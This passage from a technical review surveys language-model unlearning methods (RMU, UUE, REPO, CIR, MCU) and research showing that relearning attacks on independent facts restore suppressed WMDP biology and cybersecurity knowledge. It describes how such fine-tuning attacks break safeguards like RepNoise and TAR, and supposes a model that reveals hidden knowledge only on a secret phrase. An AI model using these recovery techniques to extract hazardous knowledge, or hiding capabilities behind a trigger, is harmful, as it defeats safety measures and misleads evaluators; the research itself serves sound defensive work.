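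*Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) protects the retained knowledge more directly. Its method, UUE, leaves the original weights unchanged and inserts a small matrix, called an adapter, after the part of each selected layer thought to store facts. UUE collects the activations that the retain set produces there, finds the directions in which they stay close to zero, and lets the adapter respond only to those directions. Activations from harmless text have almost no component along these directions, so the adapter hardly affects them.

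Within those limits, UUE pushes hazardous activations towards the opposite of a vector that would make the model more confident in its original answer. A formula gives the best adapter without further gradient descent.

Wang and colleagues can prove a bound on how much the edit disturbs the activations in the retain sample, but the proof doesn't cover what the model loses. By the same mathematics, the edit can't move a hazardous activation that lies entirely in directions the retained text uses. Dangerous virology shares most of its vocabulary and concepts with ordinary virology, so protecting more ordinary virology leaves fewer directions in which the edit can disrupt the dangerous kind.

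On Zephyr-7B, UUE lowered the biology score from 64.5% to 37.0%, while MMLU fell from 60.8% to 48.7%. Both results are worse than those originally reported for RMU. UUE still beat RMU in the paper's own tests, because the RMU baseline there was much weaker. On Yi-34B, that baseline scored 51.2% on biology, whereas Li and colleagues had reported 30.7%. The comparison probably reflects how the team tuned RMU more than it reflects the two methods. UUE also lacks one advantage of changing the weights, since anyone with the model's files can restore the original by deleting the adapters.

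RMU seems hard to tune. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, tested it on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They scored each model by multiplying its success at unlearning by its remaining MMLU performance, after correcting both for guessing. RMU raised the score of Mistral-7B from 0.28 to 0.40, but it left Llama 3.1 at 0.29 and Qwen2.5 at 0.30, and raised Olmo 3 only from 0.27 to 0.28. Zephyr-7B descends from Mistral-7B, so RMU's reputation may be partly due to the models researchers usually test it on.

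Atil and colleagues found that the best retain weight varied greatly between models, so they let the training procedure adjust it. They also replaced the squared distances in both losses with angles, so that the losses depend on an activation's direction but not its length. This improved the score on three of the models, to 0.43 for Mistral, 0.35 for Olmo and 0.33 for Qwen. On Llama the score was zero, below the untouched model's.

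### Circuit breakers and trained erasure

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues proposed in 2024, apply the same idea to harmful behaviour in general. On harmful text, their technique, representation rerouting, penalises any similarity in direction between the model's new activation and its original one, until the two are at right angles or further apart. It does not use a target vector. A retain loss like RMU's keeps the activations on harmless text in place. The aim is to make the model's output incoherent when it starts to produce something harmful, whatever the prompt.

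*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) introduces REPO, a method that applies concept erasure while training the model's weights. REPO uses pairs of continuations of the same prompt, one toxic and one harmless. It attaches a small neural network, the discriminator, to one of the model's layers and trains it to predict from each token's activation whether the token belongs to the toxic or the harmless continuation. At the same time, REPO trains the language model to make the discriminator fail. A further loss keeps the model's next-token probabilities on the harmless continuations close to the original model's.

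The discriminator is a probe, so REPO trains the weights until a nonlinear probe can't detect toxicity in the activations, whereas LEACE only prevents detection by linear probes. Using a nonlinear probe seems to reduce toxicity further. On GPT-2 Small, the toxicity of the model's output on a standard set of provocative prompts fell from 0.51 to 0.24 with a linear discriminator and to 0.19 with a two-layer one.

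On Gemma-2B, a newer model, REPO lowered toxicity on the same prompts from 0.49 to 0.22 without reducing the MMLU score. RMU lowered it to 0.36 and circuit breakers to 0.41. When Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues then retrained the models on ten toxic examples, toxicity rose only to 0.26 for REPO but to 0.58 for RMU.

This is good evidence that REPO works on toxicity, but weak evidence against RMU and circuit breakers as ways to remove hazardous knowledge. The team had to adapt both methods to a task neither was designed for, and tested them only on small models. Atil and colleagues also got poor results with an RMU-style loss, which reduced toxicity by only 2–3%. They suggest that models represent a toxic style differently from facts, with a direction that changes from layer to layer. For the same reason, REPO's success with toxic language doesn't show that it would work on virology. REPO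 also needs pairs of good and bad continuations of the same prompt, and a dangerous protocol has no obvious harmless counterpart.

### What the choice of direction does

RMU uses a random target direction. Dang and colleagues instead trained linear probes to find directions for concepts such as truthfulness, positive sentiment and refusal. They used each direction u as the target in a loss of the same form as CUT's, pushing activations on hazardous text towards h₀ + c·u. The forget sets came from WMDP, and the retain set was Wikipedia text.

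The models still unlearned. Zephyr-7B's average score on the biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to between 24.6% and 28.2% with the truthfulness, sentiment and refusal directions, about the same as with random directions. But the models also took on the behaviour that the direction represented. With the truthfulness direction, Zephyr's score on one version of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, rose from 55.0% to 62.3%. The refusal direction raised the share of harmless instructions that Llama-3-8B refused from 3.8% to 100%, while a random direction raised it only to 4.8%.

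One direction encoded an instruction to name a country's capital. The team computed it as the difference between prompts that asked for the capital and prompts that gave only the country's name. After unlearning towards that direction, Zephyr answered bare country names with the capital 69.0% of the time, up from 24.6%.

None of these test inputs concerned bioweapons or hacking, so the disruption also affects some ordinary text and is less specific to the hazardous topic than the two losses suggest. MMLU, the usual check for side effects, can miss this completely. The Llama model that refused every harmless instruction still scored 62.5% on it, compared with 63.8% before, presumably because the test only requires the model to rank the right letter above three others. A developer could use the effect deliberately, for instance to make a model decline hazardous questions politely instead of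 producing gibberish, but would have to test for side effects well beyond what MMLU measures.

Random directions mostly avoid specific side behaviours because in a space with thousands of dimensions, a random vector is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the vector for any given concept. Dang and colleagues prove a bound that, for Zephyr's 4,096 dimensions, implies at least a 98.8% chance that the cosine between the two vectors is between -0.05 and 0.05. The proof assumes that all directions are equally likely, but RMU draws every coordinate of its random vector between 0 and 1. Its vectors therefore all lie roughly 30 degrees from the vector whose coordinates are all equal, and they resemble one another. Random directions can also do damage. One Mistral-7B model trained with a random target gave no valid answer for 93.2% of the positive film reviews it had to classify, whereas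 the original model always gave one.

The direction of the push has to stay fixed during training. When the team drew a new random vector at every step, the WMDP score fell only from 54.4% to 53.1%, and the activations stayed almost parallel to the original ones, with a cosine of 0.98. This is because the loss is a squared error. If the pushes point in all directions equally often, they average out to zero, and the original activation has the lowest average loss. With a fixed vector, the cosine fell to 0.11 and the WMDP score to 26.5%. A shift at right angles to the original activation would have to be about nine times as long as that activation to produce that cosine.

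Adding a concept direction to the activations without changing any weights also failed to unlearn. It changed the model's truthfulness, but the WMDP and MMLU scores either stayed the same or fell together. The fine-tuned weights must therefore make the unlearning selective by shifting activations much more on hazardous text than on other text.

These results suggest that misdirection works by drowning out the model's original signal. If it worked by finding and deleting the model's knowledge of virology, the result should depend on using a direction related to virology. But directions for truthfulness, directions for refusal and directions with no particular meaning all work about equally well, provided they are large and consistent enough. Dang and colleagues accept that their versions may mask knowledge instead of erasing it from the weights. The experiments can't settle this, because fine-tuning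 also overwrites part of the altered layers and may destroy some knowledge, though neither loss rewards the model for destroying it.

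## The case that unlearning hides knowledge instead of removing it

Retraining an unlearned model on its forget set can't show whether the knowledge was hidden or removed, because the model may simply learn the answers again. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) avoided this problem by retraining on some of the unlearned facts and testing on others. Retraining restored most of the other facts too. They concluded that the methods they tested mostly hide what a model learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on general text.

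### What removal would mean

The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Suppose it had been founded in 1949, and a developer trained a model on that world's text and then made the model unlearn the date in the usual way. Deeb and Roger argue that if unlearning removes the information, the model's weights should differ from those of its counterpart in our world only by the random variation between any two training runs. If someone could use the weights to tell which world the model came from, even slightly better than by chance, the weights would still contain information about the date.

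In symbols, let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after ordinary training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. Unlearning has removed the information if and only if

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. If the date is equally likely beforehand to be 1948 or 1949, I is 0 when the weights are useless for guessing it and 1 when they determine it.

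The model's output doesn't matter under this definition. A model trained to avoid the correct answer by always answering "1949" still carries the information, since anyone who knows about that training can use the wrong answer to infer the right one. The definition covers only answers that can't be worked out from general knowledge. A rough sense of history is enough to infer that the WHO is less than a million years old, so unlearning its founding date shouldn't remove that answer.

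Nobody can compute this quantity for a large language model, because that would require training many models in worlds with different facts. But an attack can show that it is above zero. Suppose an attacker answers 64% of four-option questions correctly and could only have guessed without the weights. By a standard result in information theory, the attacker must be getting at least about half a bit per question from the weights, out of a possible two. A failed attack does not give an upper bound.

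### Retraining on T

The attack needs independent facts, so that knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others. The developer splits the facts at random into two sets, T and V, and applies unlearning to both. The attacker then trains the unlearned model on T and tests it on V.

For example, Juan Carlos I became king of Spain in 1975, and Pac-Man came out in 1980. Knowing the first date doesn't help anyone work out the second. If an unlearned model starts dating Pac-Man correctly after retraining on Juan Carlos and several hundred other events, the date must already have been in the weights. Retraining has weakened whatever stopped the model from answering, and the effect carries over to V because the developer applied the same unlearning to both sets. Kodama and colleagues found that, in their small networks, even retraining on unrelated clauses moved the weights back along the direction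 unlearning had pushed them.

Earlier tests retrained models on the forgotten material and measured how quickly it returned, but nobody knew what speed would count as evidence of hidden knowledge. An attacker who instead retrains on facts independent of those in V can train for much longer without teaching the model the answers in V.

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts:

| Dataset | Content | When the model learned it |
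|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major 20th-century events | Pretraining |
| MMLU | Questions from groups of subjects with little in common | Pretraining |
| WMDP-Deduped | WMDP biology and cybersecurity questions, without near-duplicates | Pretraining |
| Random Birthdays | Birth years for randomly generated names | Later fine-tuning |

In each case T had 628 questions and V had 157. To make the questions independent, the pair cut WMDP from 3,260 questions to 785, dropping those that tested a skill, such as predicting a program's output, and those that resembled one another.

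They tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3: gradient difference, random incorrect answer, and RMU. Gradient difference trains the model to predict the forget set badly while still predicting the retain set well. Random incorrect answer trains it on false statements, one for each wrong option. Unlearning used plain sentences for all three methods, whereas the retraining and the test used multiple-choice questions, so success couldn't depend on unlearning a particular format. The main results include only models that lost at most 5% of their accuracy on the retain set.

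The attack ran for six passes through T at each of six learning rates, and Deeb and Roger kept the best score on V. They summarised the result as

recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after retraining on T)

Retraining the original model as well controls for any benefit from practising the question format. For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method.

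The 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge came back, because guessing alone scores 25%. If the original model scores 68%, recovering 88% of that means scoring about 60%. That is 35 of the original model's 43 points above guessing, or 81%, so most of the knowledge was still there on either measure.

Even when RMU was set so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, retraining brought back most of the dates in Years. The need to protect the model's other abilities therefore doesn't fully explain why the methods failed. Deeb and Roger also attacked the unlearned Zephyr-7B that Li and colleagues had released with the WMDP paper, and recovered most of its lost accuracy.

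### Replications

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on Llama 3.1 with further-filtered versions of the WMDP questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent, and the last column is for the most resistant method tested.

| Facts | Original model | After RMU | After RMU and retraining on T | After the most resistant method and retraining on T |
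|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years | 68.4 | 33.0 | 64.3 | 30.9 |
| WMDP cybersecurity | 57.6 | 28.7 | 54.6 | 31.6 |
| WMDP biology | 64.0 | 26.7 | 49.8 | 26.4 |

RMU lowered MMLU from 65.1% to between 45.5% and 56.8% here, more collateral damage than Deeb and Roger had allowed, yet most of the facts still came back. The last column is an exception to the pattern, so the 88% result describes the methods of 2024, not unlearning in general. Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, attribute the near-total recovery to the 5% damage that Deeb and Roger permitted. In their own runs, only the unlearning that happened before the retain-set loss had risen by 0.1% withstood retraining.

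Other tests of older methods agree with the original result. *Erase or Hide?* (2025) describes models that scored 0% on a forget set. Retraining them on a tenth of it raised accuracy on the remaining facts to above 60% in the worst case. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that the methods that look best before retraining allow the most recovery afterwards. This is partly because a method that barely lowers accuracy leaves little to recover. For the same reason, a method that never worked can look robust when recovery is measured as the rise in accuracy, as in *Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (2025), unless the reader also checks accuracy before retraining.

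### Facts the model learned late

On Random Birthdays, the recovery rate was still high for RMU, but it was below 35% for gradient difference and random incorrect answer. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, the score after recovery was at most about 35% for these two methods, not far above guessing. They seem to have removed most of the information.

The first version of the paper reported the opposite, that retraining did recover the birthdays. Some names in that version of the dataset appeared more than once with different birth years. A conference reviewer asked about duplicates, and the result changed when Deeb and Roger replaced them.

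They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so a little further training can undo it. Alternatively, random birthdays may be unconnected to one another or to anything else the model knows, so retraining on some of them can't recover the rest. Two of their results count against this second explanation. Retraining recovered the birthdays that RMU had suppressed, and also recovered them in a stress test where the researchers knew that the information was still there.

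For the stress test, they taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% of them right. They then froze those layers and unlearned some of the birthdays by training only the second half. The retain set consisted of other people's birthdays, so the model had to suppress particular people's birthdays rather than birthdays in general. Accuracy fell to 35% on the forget set and stayed at 82% on the retain set. Retraining on T raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83%. The attack therefore works on isolated facts, at least when a model hides them in this artificial way.

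Work on models that process both images and text also suggests that facts learned late in training are easier to unlearn. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared real faces and landmarks, which two models knew from pretraining, with invented ones that the researchers had added by fine-tuning. Under identical unlearning settings, knowledge of the invented ones collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones declined much more slowly.

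They also point out that a developer can remove fine-tuned facts without harming pretrained knowledge by going back to the weights from before the fine-tuning. There is no such earlier version for pretrained facts, and Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, forgetting enough of them must damage other knowledge. *PULSE* (Kawakami, Egashira and colleagues, 2025) found that unlearning 50 invented people reduced a model's general ability by at most about 10%, while unlearning 20 celebrities reduced it by over 90%.

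These two studies measured how easily a model stops answering and with what side effects. They didn't check whether the facts would return, but they raise the same doubt about benchmarks as Random Birthdays does. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, tests knowledge of 200 fictitious authors that models learn about only through fine-tuning. By Chew and colleagues' count, six of eight earlier benchmarks for image-and-text models also rely on fine-tuned knowledge. A method that does well on these benchmarks may have done little more than reverse a recent, shallow change. Models learn hazardous virology mostly in pretraining, so success on invented authors is poor evidence that a method would remove it.

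### Can V be guessed from T?

The argument depends on T teaching the model nothing about V. Deeb and Roger checked this for Random Birthdays by retraining a model that had never seen any of the birthdays. Its best score on V was 31.2%, or 49 right answers out of 157, where guessing would give about 39. Because this was the highest score they could get, luck may explain much of the gap.

They couldn't run this control on the other three datasets, because every copy of Llama 3 was trained on text about the 20th century. For those facts, the case for independence depends on how they built the datasets.

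In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) turned TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors, into 2,000 multiple-choice questions. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on 100 to 500 of them, and its accuracy on questions about other invented authors rose significantly. The model had never seen facts about those authors, so it must have picked up something about how the questions were written. Benchmarks built on invented facts can therefore make removal look too easy or make successful removal look like failure.

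WMDP questions may contain similar clues. Sondej and Yang examined 28 cybersecurity questions. The correct answer was the longest option in 11 of the 21 questions (52%) whose accuracy rose under retraining, but in only 1 of the other 7 (14%). A model could learn from T to prefer long answers. This is weak evidence, though, because the sample is so small.

Clues of this kind probably explain only a few points of the recovery. Feng and colleagues cite an experiment in which unlearning with RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on just five samples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4%. The model can't have learned hundreds of answers from five samples, and it is unlikely to have learned a guessing strategy that happened to bring it within two points of its original score.

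The last column of Xiao and colleagues' results can also serve as a rough substitute for the missing control. After the same kind of retraining on T, those models scored between 26.4% and 31.6% on V. If T gave away many of the answers in V, their scores should have risen much further. It seems unlikely that unlearning had also made the models worse at picking up clues, because their MMLU scores had hardly changed.

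Even a model that never learned the forgotten facts may score above chance after fine-tuning. *When Forgotten Facts Return* (2026) tests this control on knowledge-graph embeddings, which are vectors that encode a network of linked facts. A model retrained from scratch without the forgotten facts still recovered some of them after the same fine-tuning. An unlearned model's gains from fine-tuning should therefore be compared with the gains of a model that was never taught the facts.

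Retraining can also repair a model that unlearning has broken. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* reports that after gradient ascent had ruined Zephyr-7B, retraining raised its accuracy on the forget set by 16.5 points, but its general accuracy rose much more, from 26.3% to 54.5%. The gain on the forget set is therefore a poor measure of how well gradient ascent targeted that set. But if nobody could have guessed the recovered facts from the retraining data, they must still have been in the weights, whatever else was broken.

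Measured recovery also depends on how the test scores answers. When Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities a retrained model gave to the letters A to D, accuracy on WMDP biology returned to its original level. When they compared the probabilities of the answers written out in full, accuracy didn't recover in the same way, particularly for models unlearned with NPO, a method that trains a model to disprefer the forget set. Retraining may restore a model's ability to recognise a right answer before its ability to produce one. Recognition still requires information about the answer, so this difference doesn't show that unlearning removed the knowledge. But an 88% recovery rate on multiple-choice questions could overstate how much practical help an attacker would get.

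### Does low recovery prove removal?

High recovery on independent facts is strong evidence that unlearning hid them, but low recovery is much weaker evidence that it removed them. Deeb and Roger acknowledge this, giving the example of a model that hides each fact in a separate part of the network, so that uncovering one does not uncover the others.

In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) suggest that ordinary unlearning adds one shared "inhibitor" that suppresses the whole forget set, and that retraining on any part of the set disables it. Their method splits the forget set into parts A, B and C. It unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C, then unlearns A and B while keeping C, and finally unlearns all three. This should give A its own inhibitor, which retraining on B or C won't disable.

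They applied this to Zephyr-7B with RMU and the WMDP questions. After ordinary RMU, retraining on the questions in C brought accuracy on A to 43%. After the layered version, it reached only 26%, so the usual test would suggest that A had been removed. But retraining on plain text about C raised accuracy on A to 36%. Retraining on B gave 31% with questions and 44% with plain text. Changing the format uncovered knowledge that the standard attack had missed.

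A model can pass the retraining test and still have the knowledge. Suppose a developer trains a model to use its knowledge of virology only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, and finds a way to make this restriction survive fine-tuning. An attacker who doesn't know the phrase retrains the model on T and recovers nothing, so the model passes. But anyone with the phrase can get the virology, so the mutual information is still high. If the developer then used the same technique without a secret phrase and every attack failed again, there would be little reason to believe that the knowledge was gone.

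This objection holds only if a lock can withstand fine-tuning, and the early attempts didn't. RepNoise adds noise to a model's harmful representations to make them hard to retrain. Deeb and Roger broke it by searching over more learning rates and training lengths. The model then did as well on V as the original did with the same fine-tuning. They note that another technique, TAR, fails when the attacker trains a small set of parameters instead of the whole model.

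Their formal standard accounts for the problem because it judges an unlearning method by the best attack anyone can mount with the weights and T, and retraining on T is only one such attack. As developers get better at resisting retraining, a low recovery rate becomes weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone. This applies to the near-chance scores that Xiao and colleagues report for their most resistant method.

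## The case that removal after training can be made to last

Researchers who still believe in unlearning concede that a little retraining can undo the older methods. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, found that 16 steps of fine-tuning could reverse leading unlearning methods. But such a consistent failure probably has a cause, which developers might be able to fix if they knew it. Three suggested causes are that unlearning hardly moves the weights, that it changes activations mainly in directions that retraining restores first, and that it leaves the circuit that encodes the knowledge in place. Other researchers train the model against simulated attacks without first settling on a cause.

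### Weights that barely move

Researchers can't easily check how a large language model would respond to the same retraining if it had never learned the material. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) therefore used image classifiers, which are small enough to train again from scratch. Most of its experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. The forget set was 500 of these photographs.

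A classifier recognises a photograph of a typical aeroplane whether or not that photograph was in its training data, so forgetting it has no measurable effect. The team therefore chose atypical aeroplanes, which a network recognises largely by memorising them. A network trained from scratch without these photographs recognised just under 50% of them.

Several unlearning methods lowered accuracy on the forgotten photographs to about that level. The team then fine-tuned each network on the retain set alone, which contains none of those photographs. Accuracy on the forgotten photographs rose to nearly 100% in networks unlearned with circuit breakers, SCRUB or a method that assigns random labels. The network trained from scratch stayed at about 50% after the same fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the retain set therefore doesn't supply the answers, so the unlearned networks must have kept them.

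To find out why some methods resisted better than others, Siddiqui and colleagues treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and measured how far unlearning had moved it. The methods that failed had barely moved the weights, while those that resisted better had moved them further, usually because they penalised large weights during fine-tuning.

The team also tested linear mode connectivity, which is whether a straight path between two sets of weights passes only through networks that work. With original weights θ₀ and unlearned weights θᵤ, they built the blends

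θ(a) = (1 − a)·θ₀ + a·θᵤ

for values of a between 0 and 1 and measured the accuracy of each. If accuracy stays high all the way, the two networks are linearly connected. If it collapses in the middle, there is a barrier between them. The original network and the one trained from scratch had a barrier between them, although both started from the same random weights. So did the original and the more resistant unlearned networks. SCRUB produced no barrier, which suggests that fine-tuning could slide the weights straight back.

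Three methods build on these measurements. Weight Distortion adds random noise to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set to repair the damage. Weight Dist Reg trains on the retain set while rewarding distance from the original weights. CBFT builds a barrier by raising the loss at the midpoint between the two networks. The first two resisted retraining much better than earlier methods. CBFT did less well, even though it produced the largest barrier. Its weights had moved relatively little, so distance predicted resistance to retraining better than barrier size did.

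But distance from the original weights can't be enough to make removal last. If a developer swaps two neurons in a layer along with all their connections, the weights change but the network computes exactly what it did before. Enough swaps would put the network far from the original, usually with a barrier in between, without removing any knowledge. Noise probably works because it destroys fine detail throughout the network, and training on the retain set rebuilds only the detail that the retained photographs need.

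That rebuilding does damage that is hard to repair. The most resistant methods also had the lowest accuracy on new photographs, even though the developer could repair the network with its entire remaining training set. A language model's developer would have far more to repair. Sondej and Yang report that fixing a damaged language model is prohibitively slow and expensive because large-scale pretraining has tuned the weights so finely.

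The attacks were also fairly mild. Most lasted ten passes through the data at a low learning rate, so it isn't clear whether the remedies would withstand a more persistent attacker. Recovery was a little weaker when the team retrained the network on photographs it had never seen instead of the retained ones, which suggests that familiar examples help to recover the removed ones.

### Why repairing one fact repairs another

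Sondej and Yang's explanation starts with how training changes the weights. Part of a layer multiplies an incoming activation a by a matrix of weights. A training step changes that matrix by the product of a and a gradient vector, which gives the direction in which the output should move. On another input with activation b, the same change moves the output by an amount proportional to the dot product a·b, so training on one input affects another more when their activations have more in common.

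A made-up example shows how strong this can be. The first coordinate of an activation means "a sentence about a capital city", the second "France" and the third "Spain". The sentence about Paris has the activation (10, 1, 0) and the one about Madrid has (10, 0, 1). The Paris activation's dot product with itself is 101, and its dot product with the Madrid activation is 100. Unlearning Paris therefore disrupts Madrid 99% as strongly as it disrupts Paris. An attacker who then retrains the model on Madrid repairs Paris almost as much as Madrid, without mentioning France.

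Sondej and Yang found that, in a model with a billion weights, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as strongly, judging by the similarity of the weight updates. If unlearning a dangerous fact about a virus similarly damages general ideas in biology, then retraining on any biology text will restore both the ideas and the fact.

Their remedy, Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR), removes the shared part of the activations before computing the update. In the example, it would reduce the Paris activation to (0, 1, 0), whose dot product with the Madrid activation is zero. The update would then leave the model's knowledge of Madrid intact, so there would be no damage for retraining on Madrid to repair.

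In practice, the coordinates have no labels, so CIR runs the forget set through the model and applies principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. CIR assumes that whatever many passages have in common is irrelevant to any single fact, so it removes the average activation and the 24 leading components from the activations. It does the same with 36 components of the gradients, then computes the update from what is left. It recalculates the components after every pass through the data.

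CIR also needs a loss that specifies what to disrupt. Sondej and Yang apply theirs to the MLP, the part of each layer where models seem to store most of their facts. If m₀ is the MLP's original output and m its current one, the loss is

max(0, m · m₀) / (average squared length of the original outputs)

Circuit breakers use the cosine between the two vectors instead, which training can lower by adding a large unrelated vector while leaving the original content intact. Adding a vector at right angles to m₀ doesn't change the dot product, so training with the dot-product loss has to shrink the original content itself. This addresses the suspicion that RMU mostly masks the model's knowledge.

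Losses on internal activations prevented the model from producing a hazardous answer and from picking it out in a multiple-choice question. Even the best losses on the model's output only prevented it from producing the answer.

Sondej and Yang used their method, CIR, to unlearn WMDP facts from Llama 3.1, stopping when the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. They then attacked the model by retraining it for 100 passes on other facts from the same field. CIR lowered accuracy after the attack 80 times as much as circuit breakers did on biology and 30 times as much on cybersecurity, even though the researchers had allowed circuit breakers to do 30 times as much damage to the model. These ratios overstate CIR's advantage, because circuit breakers had barely lowered accuracy.

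Sondej and Yang found the 0.1% limit by trial and error. It was the highest limit at which the unlearning done beforehand survived the attack in their 50 runs, and it may not be right for another model. The broader pattern held when they let CIR do up to 1% damage, since the extra unlearning hardly lowered accuracy after retraining.

### Directions that retraining restores first

Xiao and colleagues measured this process directly. They took the MLP activations of Llama 3.1 on the forget set and found their principal components. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, followed by a long tail of minor ones. For each component, they then compared the original activation h₀, the activation hᵤ after unlearning and the activation hᵣ after retraining, using only the part of each that lies along that component:

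change ratio = |hᵤ − h₀| / (the sum of |hᵤ − h₀| over all components)

recovery ratio = (hᵤ − hᵣ) / (hᵤ − h₀)

The change ratio is the component's share of the total change unlearning caused. The recovery ratio is the fraction of the component's change that retraining undid. If unlearning moves a coordinate from 10 to 2 and retraining brings it back to 9, the recovery ratio is 7/8, or 87.5%.

Every unlearning method they examined made most of its changes along the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there. It reversed much less along the minor ones. Xiao and colleagues derived an approximate formula for this:

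recovery ratio ≈ 1 − exp(−c σ² T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along the component, T is the number of retraining steps, and c is a constant that depends on things like the learning rate. Suppose cσ² is 0.05 for a dominant component. After 60 steps, cσ²T is 3 and retraining has undone 95% of the change. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, retraining has undone only 3% by then and would need 6,000 steps to undo 95%.

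Taken literally, the formula implies that removal only delays recovery, because every component with some variance eventually recovers. Xiao and colleagues have a second argument for why minor components should resist recovery even under unlimited retraining. Dominant components carry features that many passages share, so the training signals from different passages reinforce one another, while minor components carry details specific to one passage, and signals about unrelated details cancel out. This is plausible when the attacker retrains on other facts, but it gives no protection when the retraining text contains the forgotten facts or closely related ones.

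Their method, minor-component unlearning (MCU), removes the average and the leading components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss rewards only changes along the minor components. MCU can be combined with CIR, because MCU changes what the loss measures while CIR filters the weight updates. The table shows the results on WMDP cybersecurity questions. The original model scored 57.6% on these questions and 65.1% on MMLU. "MLP Breaking" is Sondej and Yang's loss without the CIR filter.

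| Method | MMLU | After unlearning | After retraining on other facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 52.8 | 28.7 | 54.6 |
| RMU + MCU | 49.3 | 28.8 | 53.9 |
| RMU + CIR | 64.1 | 28.0 | 50.5 |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 31.7 | 43.3 |
| MLP Breaking | 61.8 | 27.3 | 55.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 65.0 | 20.2 | 37.2 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.7 | 25.9 | 31.6 |

The method in the last row is a big improvement on RMU. It also suggests that lasting unlearning doesn't have to ruin the model, since the most resistant method in the table lowers MMLU by less than half a point, compared with twelve for RMU.

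The table supports the theory about minor components less clearly. Adding MCU to RMU alone has almost no effect here, though it helped more with the dates of historical events. Most of the gain comes from CIR and a loss that shrinks the original content. MCU then lowers the score by another 5.6 points. A control experiment suggests that this last gain has the cause Xiao and colleagues propose. When they removed 32 random directions instead of the leading ones, accuracy after retraining was 37.6%, no better than without MCU.

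Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an alternative to MCU, did even better on these questions. It looks for weights at which the unlearning survives small changes to the weights. Combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, it held accuracy after retraining to 28.5%. MCU kept accuracy lower on biology (26.4%, against 31.4% with SAM) and on historical dates (30.9% against 36.9%), so it is the better choice overall, but evidently more than one method can provide most of the benefit.

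The scores are less reassuring than they look because they measure the average probability the model gives to the right option, rather than the share of questions it would get right. A model that always gave 31.6% to the right answer and 22.8% to each of the others would get every question right by choosing the most probable option. No real model is likely to be so consistent, but a score slightly above 25% can hide more usable knowledge than the same score on an ordinary test. The held-out questions were also few, about 40 on cybersecurity and 30 on biology, so differences of two or three points mean little.

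The retraining ran for 100 passes through the WMDP questions, and the reported score is the highest smoothed value along the way, so training longer on the same data would probably not help an attacker much. Xiao and colleagues also tried retraining the unlearned model to reproduce the original model's activations on some of the forgotten facts. On the held-out cybersecurity facts, accuracy rose only from 25.8% to 28.7% with the full combination, whereas a model unlearned by gradient ascent went from 25.2% to 58.6%. No real attacker would need this method, since anyone able to use it already has the original model, but it is a good test of whether the unlearning can withstand a direct attack.

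The gains varied between models. With the same combination, accuracy on cybersecurity after retraining was 24.3% for Gemma 2 and 36.4% for Qwen3, which still had much of its lost accuracy to recover.

A more serious limit is that these methods have been tested on only a small number of facts. Sondej and Yang started from 112 biology facts and 165 cybersecurity facts in their final tests, with three short sentences for each. The obstacle to removing more is writing the facts down, since CIR needed only one or two seconds per fact on a single graphics processor. Existing collections of hazardous text consist mostly of harmless sentences, and Sondej and Yang found that unnecessary words in the forget set made the unlearning more disruptive. A complete list of short, precise statements about dangerous virology would take experts a great deal of work, and the list would itself be dangerous.

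The list might also have to cover several languages. Unlearning the English sentence about Paris carried over 54% as strongly to the German version, 48% to the Spanish, 16% to the Russian and 4% to the Portuguese, again judging by the similarity of weight updates. These figures are for ordinary unlearning of one fact in a small model, but retraining in another language is an obvious attack to test.

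### The circuit that stays in place

In the tiny logic networks of Kodama and colleagues, researchers can watch the knowledge come back. A typical network has 16 true-or-false inputs and has to recognise four clauses of four inputs each. In its first layer, some neurons detect a clause by giving large positive weights to its four inputs, while others suppress false alarms. Gradient ascent left the original encoding almost untouched, and so did a second method, the task vector, in which the developer trains the network further on the unwanted clause and subtracts the resulting change in weights from the original weights.

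The old and new encodings of the clause pointed in almost the same direction. The cosine distance between them, where 0 means the same direction and 1 means right angles, was at most 0.002 after gradient ascent and 0.017 after the task vector. When the team retrained the task-vector networks only on other clauses, the forgotten clause returned within 60 passes in 83% of runs, at a median of 14 passes.

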